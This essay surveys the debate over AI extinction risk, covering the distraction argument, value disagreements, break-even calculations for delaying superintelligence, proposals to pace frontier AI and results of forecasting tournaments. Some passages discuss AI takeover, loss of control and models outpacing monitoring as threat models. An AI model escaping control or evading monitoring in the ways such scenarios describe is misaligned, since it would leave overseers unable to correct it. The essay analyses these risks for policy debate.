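Mitchell makes a causal claim, that talk of extinction reduces attention to harms such as bias and disinformation, and a comparative claim, that those harms deserve the attention more. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the case at length in the magazine Noema in 2023. They argued that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, money spent on one problem is not available for another, and people take cues from one another about what to attend to. In their view, treating extinction as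 a global priority must therefore take attention and resources away from work on surveillance, privacy or the fate of workers. They argued that it could also produce the wrong rules. For instance, restricting the open release of AI models might help prevent a runaway system, but could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

Richards and colleagues object to ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, though they do not ask anyone to stop researching it. They compare it to an asteroid strike, on which societies spend little because it is so improbable. The comparison fails if the probability of extinction from AI is 10%. If astronomers gave an asteroid a 10% chance of destroying the Earth, few people would complain that deflecting it distracted from climate change. Richards and colleagues seem to recognize this, since they ask why anyone who finds the AI risk plausible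 would not simply stop all AI research. Their ranking follows from their forecast that extinction is extremely unlikely, so someone who thinks it more likely could share every value in the essay and still reject the ranking.

They also compare the worriers' case to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes even a tiny probability decisive. The comparison is a fair reply to someone who argues from a one-in-a-billion chance, but not to Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, which is alarming even if the penalty is finite.

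The causal part of the argument is easier to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 in the United States in February 2024, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain that May, and the third had 4,800 in the United States in June. Participants read five news headlines, each with its opening text, on one of three topics (AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits), while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

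The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The existential headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
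|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, only the +0.18 was clearly significant, and it counts against the distraction argument. The −0.42 fits the argument but narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study did not replicate it. Participants in every group of that study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

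This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least in the few minutes before they answer a survey. But Richards and colleagues were mainly worried about scarcity, which ratings don't capture because a respondent can give every risk a nine out of ten. A legislature that spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on others. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank outcomes in the first two studies, which comes closer to a forced choice, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists as open questions how institutions set their agendas, where funding and expertise go, and what regulators attend to.

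*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support in politics for the claim that discussing existential risk distracts from immediate harms. Attention to those harms has held steady or grown as discussion of existential risk has spread. This is evidence against a large effect but doesn't rule out a smaller one, because attention to immediate harms might have grown faster without the competition. A better test would compare budgets, hearings and bills in places where the debate about extinction began at different times.

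Even a perfect test would not settle how much distraction is tolerable, because that depends on the risk of extinction. Any distraction is too much if the risk is one in 100 million, but a good deal of it would be justified if the risk is 10%.

### Values that a shared probability leaves open

People who agree on the probability of catastrophe can still disagree about whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist matter, while on an impersonal view, extinction is also bad because it prevents all later generations from existing.

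People can also disagree about whether losing control is bad in itself. Tegmark described to The Hub a world in which nobody attacks anyone, but machines outcompete people at every job and every decision until "it's not our future anymore". He expected this to end badly, but suppose people stayed rich and healthy for good while having no say in anything important. Someone who cares only about well-being would find little to regret, while someone who values self-government might call it a catastrophe. When the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, put a similar scenario to Mitchell, she replied that it would not happen, so they did not discuss whether it would be bad.

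A third disagreement is over who may impose a risk on whom. A company that accepts a 5% chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on billions of people without asking them. A government that forbids the technology also imposes a risk, because some of its citizens will die of diseases that AI might have cured. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that a state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs protects a developer more than a bystander who thinks the developer is endangering her.

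### The price of a year's delay

The cost of waiting can be put in numbers. About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion. Take someone who counts only people now alive and assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would end all those deaths. Let *r* be the risk of extinction if it arrives now, *s* the risk if it arrives a year later, and *d* the share of people who die of other causes in the meantime, which is 60 million / 8 billion, or 0.75%. Going ahead now saves an expected share 1 − *r* of the people alive today. Waiting saves (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*). Waiting is therefore better if

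*r* − *s* > *d*(1 − *s*)

When the risk is small, the right-hand side is about 0.75 percentage points, so a year's delay has to cut the risk of extinction by more than that. The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change one at a time:

| Changed assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 points |
| The risk would still be 50% after the wait | 0.38 points |
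| AI gives everyone ten more years of life instead of ending death | 0.15 points |
| Less dangerous AI would find the same cures just as soon | About zero |
| Ten future people count for each person now alive | 0.07 points |
| A death that AI causes is ten times as bad as a natural one | 0.08 points |
| Each year of waiting adds a 0.1-point risk of extinction from other causes, which AI would remove | 0.85 points |

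In the third row, the people who die during the wait lose ten years each, or 600 million years in total. In an extinction, the average person would lose about 50 years, the 40 they could have expected anyway plus the extra ten, for a total of 400 billion. The loss from delay is 0.15% of the loss from extinction. In the fifth row, extinction means the loss of 88 billion lives instead of 8 billion, while the loss from delay is still 60 million. Only the fifth and sixth rows change a value judgment, but the other rows, which change a forecast, move the threshold just as much.

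The formula also shows how people with identical values can reach opposite conclusions. LeCun put the risk below 0.01%, and a year's delay can't reduce it by more than that, so by this formula he should never wait. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should wait if a year of safety research would bring it down to 9.3%. Someone who expects it to stay near 95% should wait even if the research would lower it by only 0.04 percentage points.

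### Bostrom's surgery and the patients who never consented

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through a fuller version of this calculation. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model has two options, launching at once or never launching. People now have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching carries a probability *x* of immediate extinction, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *x* below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

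Few people face a choice between building AI now and never building it, so Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls over time. In most cases the best delay is a few years at most. It is longest when safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little while people go on dying. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, because the extra centuries of life count for less. A better quality of life after AI shortens it.

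In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who admires much of Bostrom's earlier work, attacks the paper as reckless. He objects that it leaves out future generations, whom Bostrom did much to bring into the debate. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people's answers might depend heavily on their age and health.

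His most serious objection is about consent. A patient chooses surgery for herself, but whoever launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone. Häggström concedes that requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's own figures help to show why an average is not enough. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year, so in the formula above, a year's delay is worth it to her if it cuts the risk by at least 0.07 percentage points. For a patient with a 10% chance of dying this year, the cut would have to be about 10 points, so no single launch date is best for both of them.

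In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complained that the calculation assumed away most of the moral problems. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one. He saw it as one component of a more plausible view, worth examining by itself. That is reasonable, but only people who hold the person-affecting view alone can use the 97% figure to decide how much risk to accept.

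*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by asking how much risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster economic growth. With a realistic aversion to risk, the planner would spend a great deal to make extinction less likely, and might give up the technology if some risk remained. The result reverses only if greater wealth can improve a person's life at any one time without limit. Part of the contrast with Bostrom probably comes from the benefit each considers. The paper considers extra wealth, which matters less to people the more they already have, whereas Bostrom considers longer lives, and a second lifetime may be worth nearly as much as the first.

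### How much of the quarrel is about values

Most of the public dispute is less about values than it sounds. LeCun would abandon AI that nobody could make safe, and in a later collaboration between the two camps, even skeptics called a 1% risk far too high. Amodei builds the technology despite his own high estimate of the danger, but this may not mean he tolerates more risk than they do. Häggström reports that Amodei insists pushing forward is the only way to go. If Amodei means that others would build it anyway, and less carefully, he could find a 5% risk as appalling as Yudkowsky and Soares do and disagree with them only about what stopping would achieve.

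Bostrom and Häggström both think that AI could well destroy humanity, but they disagree about values, or at least about which values deserve a calculation. Disputes like theirs are easy to overlook if one listens only to debates between worriers and skeptics. For the same reason, Koçak and colleagues' figure of 11% for evaluative disagreements may be too low.

Values matter most when the risk is small but not tiny. Someone who counts only the living, and accepts the other assumptions of the simple calculation, can never justify a year's delay if the total risk is below 0.75%. Someone who also counts ten future people for each living one can justify it for any risk above 0.07%, provided the delay removes enough of that risk. Between those two figures, they can agree on the facts and still reach opposite conclusions. The superforecasters' answers on Carlsmith's premises multiply to 0.2%, which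 is inside that range. LeCun's figure is below it. Nearly all the prominent worriers give figures far above it, where the decisive question is how quickly a delay would make AI safer.

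## Disagreement about policy: what should be done

People who give the same odds of disaster can disagree about how much safer a delay would make AI, so a policy position is a poor guide to someone's P(doom). Running the dependency test in both directions helps show how far a policy dispute depends on the size of the risk. This means looking for people who back the same policy but disagree about the risk, and for people who agree about the risk but back different policies. If both are easy to find, agreeing on a probability would leave much of the dispute unresolved.

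### Opposite forecasts, the same measures

The authors of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* expect very different futures. In their joint article, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they nevertheless agree on a list of policies:

- Companies should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test systems during training as well as at the end.
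- The law should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers.
- Governments should build up enough technical expertise to track AI and evaluate it.
- Current AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centers, nuclear weapons or government decisions.
- Governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which a company uses AI to improve AI very quickly out of public view.
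- AI should spread through the economy, though not as fast as possible and not into everything.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automated research would run away like this, but they still want openness about it because the public needs to know about safety incidents in either case.

The authors agree most firmly about today's systems. All of them say that alignment is unsolved and that nobody should rely on it as the only defense. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to limit the damage if alignment fails, while the *AI 2027* authors expect those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. The *AI 2027* authors also think it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI once someone has rigorously shown that it is aligned or under adequate control.

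These measures were easy to agree on because they have little downside if either side turns out to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies "no regret" in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. But agreement has not been enough to get them enacted. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the same institute, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, audits or protection for safety researchers.

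Some people reach the same policy from opposite premises. *AI is not normal technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor "deeply wrong" about how easily people can control AI, but says their policy conclusions may be right, because slowing down defenses while adversaries improve their attacks is especially dangerous with such an abnormal technology. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) supports slowing AI on the grounds that smoother progress is faster in the end.

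### The same fear, different policies

Many people worried about catastrophic AI risk want to halt the development of advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Other people who worry about catastrophic risk help build AI. Carlsmith, whose estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe rose above 10% in 2022, now works at Anthropic. Writing for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that safe development needs three things, one of which is the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a similar estimate of the danger but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible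 and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Amodei also argues that the chance of disaster from AI isn't fixed, since developers' choices change it. He hopes a careful company can start a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in that practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

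People who worry about catastrophic AI risk disagree about whether a slowdown within the United States would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Amodei, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race anyway, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland reads Amodei as thinking that a slowdown within the United States could probably make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that making the risk that small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and that an international deal is therefore probably necessary.

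How long alignment will take and what China would accept are questions of fact, but a P(doom) doesn't reveal anyone's answers to them.

Supporters of a halt also disagree with one another. Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes campaigns that focus on getting companies to stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, one company pauses alone, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if no rival follows.

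### The July 2026 letter, claim by claim

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By September, 1,386 employees had signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The table sorts their claims.

| Claim | Question in dispute | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. | Are they close? | Fact |
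| AI's capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. | Would automated research have this effect? | Fact |
| Society may need the option to buy time. | Is the option worth preparing before anyone knows whether they will use it? | Policy |
| Companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. | Would any of them do so? | Fact |
| The world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. | Could governments verify a slowdown today? | Fact |
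| The US government should support an international effort to develop those tools. | Should it, and what counts as pacing? | Policy and definition |

The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to use them yet, so people with quite different aims could sign. In the personal comments beneath the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

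The Institute for Progress, a think tank also known as IFP, reduced the letter to three claims and assessed each:

- *Companies are close to fully automating AI research and development.* IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards this, though it is uncertain when full automation will arrive. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. The evidence that AI can choose which experiments are worth running is less clear.
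- *Automating it would pose serious risks.* IFP considers this plausible if progress accelerates, but hard to evaluate. Attackers might gain new abilities before defenders were ready, models might improve faster than companies' methods of monitoring them, or one company might keep far better AI than everyone else has.
- *An option to pace is a good response.* IFP's verdict is that this depends on the implementation, because "pacing" is vague and could describe many policies.

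IFP words the automation claim more strongly than the signatories did. The signatories wrote that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", while IFP says the signatories claimed that the companies *are* close to automating it *fully*. A critic could refute IFP's version without refuting the original.

IFP offers a conditional version of pacing. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP suggests that concrete thresholds might let people with different forecasts compromise. This seems right, since someone who thinks no company will cross a threshold should expect the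 rule to impose almost no burden. People would still have to agree on where to set the thresholds and who measures whether a company has crossed them.

For now, IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures. They include giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the government's AI testing body) at least $84 million a year and working on technology to check whether companies and countries are keeping an agreement.

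### How much time "pacing" would buy

Two people who both support "pacing" may mean different things by it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) uses the word to mean making sure companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it. This does not require halting training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability arrives in a given jurisdiction. A rule that made companies wait for evaluators, without changing when dangerous systems arrived, could be pacing in Amodei's sense but not in the AI Futures Project's. Following Chalmers's method, we can set the word aside and ask both people how many months later a system of a given ability should arrive.

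In September, Amodei said a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

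Lifland estimated how much these measures would delay AI, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
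| 60-to-90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The six-week delay achieves little because research continues during it. Waiting periods have a similar weakness, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. None of these measures comes close to the year or two that Amodei wanted. However, both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent. Lifland also thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is a little too low.

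The estimates also measure only time. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, and their work might reduce the risk more than a delay of a few days would. By the break-even calculation for a year's delay, a three-day delay would need to cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.006 percentage points to be worthwhile.

Häggström thinks the whole approach is wrong. He compared Amodei's September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After the November essay, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) changed the 50 to 85, and Häggström still wants to stop the car. The metaphor assumes that the driver learns nothing by moving. Amodei would probably dispute that assumption before he disputed the speed, because he thinks developers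 learn how to make AI safe partly by studying more capable models.

Others object to who would set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but does not think the industry should regulate itself, least of all under the head of the leading company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

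### Resilience or nonproliferation

Pacing affects when powerful AI arrives. Nonproliferation limits who can have it, through measures such as export controls on chips, licenses for developers and bans on releasing models that anyone can download and run. Resilience is the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it.

Most of the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor list, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and stronger democratic institutions, do not conflict with other goals. But their list also includes open models, competition between developers and several competing regulators, which they acknowledge could make a superintelligence harder to control. Limiting powerful AI to a few developers might help governments contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate wealth and power, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the more serious danger.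 They therefore doubt that compromise will work, and recommend cautiously promoting open models and competition for now while preparing to change course.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that nonproliferation would not achieve its own goal. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the methods for building AI are widely known and the costs keep falling. They estimate that restrictions can keep a dangerous capability scarce for a few months at most, so governments that wanted more time would have to impose increasingly harsh controls. If everyone relied on a few models, one flaw could affect everyone, as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Better software, faster patching and rewards for reporting vulnerabilities made the internet safer without restricting who could use it.

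This argument is strong when the harm is a cyberattack, because hospitals and power companies can recover and improve their defenses. It is much weaker when the harm is a permanent loss of control. Resilience is enough only if a rogue system can be stopped after it has done some damage, so the argument again depends on Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment. "A few months" sounds negligible to someone who expects decades of gradual change, but if Christiano is right, it could be half the time left.

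The positions are closer than their labels suggest. IFP wants both stronger resilience and tighter controls on chips. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree, but say they are not an effective way to keep dangerous capabilities scarce. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but object to treating slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe.

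### False alarms and late alarms

Any restriction might prove needless, and any delay in restricting might prove fatal. Suppose a restriction costs *C*, a catastrophe would cost *L*, the probability of catastrophe without the restriction is *p*, and the restriction would remove a share *e* of that risk. The restriction is worth its cost if

*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little. If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as the effects of a restriction, and the restriction would halve the risk, then it is justified whenever the probability of catastrophe without it is above 0.02%.

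Someone can accept a much higher *p* and still oppose a pause by disputing the other quantities. In the forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. wolajacy also argues that AI depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause could last indefinitely. If that made *C* a tenth of *L*, a restriction that halved the risk would be justified only when *p* was above 20%. Grace finds this fear strange, and compares refusing to stop with not letting someone put out the fire you are in because you might never get warm again. Grace argues that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it.

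Kapoor and Narayanan worry about a different lasting harm, that emergency powers would become permanent. Their example is the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, a technology that later became the basis of online banking. The example partly supports Grace, because courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back. IFP adds that waiting too long could produce bad restrictions, since a frightened public might demand a ban on data centers. So even someone who mainly fears overregulation has a reason to prepare early.

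### What would outlast agreement on the probability

Suppose everyone agreed there is a 10% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe if companies continue as they are. The dispute over whether to prepare for a slowdown would probably end, since even people who doubt the danger support many of the preparations. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restrictions based on controversial beliefs would no longer apply, because this belief would not be controversial, but they could still object that nonproliferation doesn't work.

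Most of the dispute between Amodei and Lifland would remain even if they agreed that the probability of catastrophe was 10%. One person might think that a pause would cut the 10% to 1%, and another that it would cut it only to 9% because China would keep developing AI. Asking each of them for the probability of catastrophe under each policy would reveal this disagreement. Evidence about verification technology or China's intentions could then change their minds, even if it didn't change the 10%.

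The disputes over values would be harder to end. A section heading in Mowshowitz's reply to Alexander calls building something that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning wrong whatever good it might lead to. Someone who believes this need not change their mind on learning that a careful company lowers the overall risk. Karpf could accept every figure in Amodei's essays and still deny that Amodei should set the pace. If a pause would be permanent, Grace and wolajacy would have to decide whether a future without superintelligence is worse than a 10% chance of no future.

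## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels settled

Worriers and skeptics do not agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe. The most ambitious attempt to narrow the gap was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields related to existential risk, including AI, nuclear weapons and biology.

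The organizers wanted to know whether people with opposed views could persuade one another, and whether those who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future. Two of them had already argued, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock 2022), that forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

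### The tournament and its forecasts

The tournament had four stages. Participants made individual forecasts, then compared and revised them in teams, and each team wrote up the main arguments for higher and lower numbers. The organizers offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. In 2022 they could not yet check forecasts about 2100, so for questions about the years after 2030 they used a method called reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the most accurate predictions of those answers scored highest.

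The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the groups' median estimates for all causes combined. The table shows them alongside the estimates for AI, where the experts are AI specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
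| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

Extinction here includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, and a catastrophe is the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Neither definition covers a world in which people survive but permanently lose control, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

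The medians don't show most of the disagreement. About 5% of participants put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at about one in a million or less, and another 5% put it at 37% or more. These figures exclude seven people who answered exactly zero.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and was now six times as high. On the logarithmic scale used earlier to divide up the gap with Carlsmith, 82% of the difference remained. So the two groups disagreed mostly about what would happen once AGI existed, and much less about whether it was coming. This result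 is rough because only about two dozen experts answered and the follow-up question did not require AI to be the cause of the extinction.

The two groups' estimates of the danger differed by a factor of eight, but both gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

### Why so few minds changed

Four months of discussion hardly moved either side, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next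 few years, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The first of these observations could reflect sound reasoning, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable should give moderate forecasts for the next two years and extreme ones for 2100. The second is harder to excuse, because the participants were rewarded for predicting one another's answers correctly.

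The payments may have contributed, because under reciprocal scoring a participant could be certain that the other side was wrong, predict its answer exactly, and collect the reward without reconsidering anything. People who scored well on this measure also tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. That is weak evidence for the skeptics' view, since the superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

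Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave more mundane reasons. They had argued in written comments with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details were hard to remember. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in detail. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters.

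Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions and would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability. Many of the other superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype of the kind that had led to earlier disappointments. McCluskey's main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI would ever understand causality. That person began to think the problem might be solvable after reading Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causality. The two had found one source of their disagreement, though McCluskey guessed that there were others they never reached. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project, with 22 participants, in which the two sides worked together to find the questions behind their disagreement.

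The lack of movement therefore mainly shows that this kind of argument didn't work. It is weak evidence that no argument could resolve the disagreement.

The medians may depend on who was sampled and how the questions were asked. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The format of the answers can also change the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning. Nobody has established how much this affects experts and superforecasters. The effect on them is probably smaller because they are more used to such numbers, but the public's estimates differed by a factor of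 750,000, so even a much smaller effect could matter.

### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. These questions concerned the near future of AI, energy, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual AI outcomes. The last column divides the first figure by the second.

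| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| The best score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| The best score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
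| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Climate technology helps to explain how the experts lost their lead. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but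 less accurate on climate technology. Their success on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own field.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

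The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. They would presumably do worst when a trend breaks, which is what the worriers are warning about. Their success therefore doesn't show that either the growthers or the base-raters were right in the earlier dispute about evidence.

### How much the scores should move a reader

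To use a forecasting record as evidence in a dispute between two people or groups:

1. Keep only the questions on which they gave clearly different forecasts in advance.
2. For each, divide the probability that one side gave to the actual outcome by the probability that the other side gave.
3. Multiply these ratios together, but only as far as the outcomes are independent.
4. Check that the questions bear on the step of the argument where the two sides part.

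The product from the third step is called a likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The experts' probabilities for the four AI outcomes multiply to 0.2% and the superforecasters' to 0.003%, a ratio of about 65 to 1. A reader who began by thinking the two groups' views of AI progress equally likely to be right would end up 98% sure of the experts'.

That is far too confident, because the outcomes are not independent. All four depended on how fast large language models improved, and anyone who had foreseen the gold medal would have expected high scores on the three benchmarks too. In the extreme case where the medal guarantees the other three, the probability of all four is the probability of the medal. The ratio is then 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7 to 1, and the same reader ends up 79% sure. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, but nobody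 can calculate it because the participants were never asked how likely they thought all four outcomes were together.

Beating the superforecasters also doesn't make the experts right. Someone who gave each of the four outcomes a 60% chance would have beaten the experts by the same 65 to 1. The four were also picked because they had the most striking results of the AI questions, and given the near tie over all 38, they support only limited conclusions.

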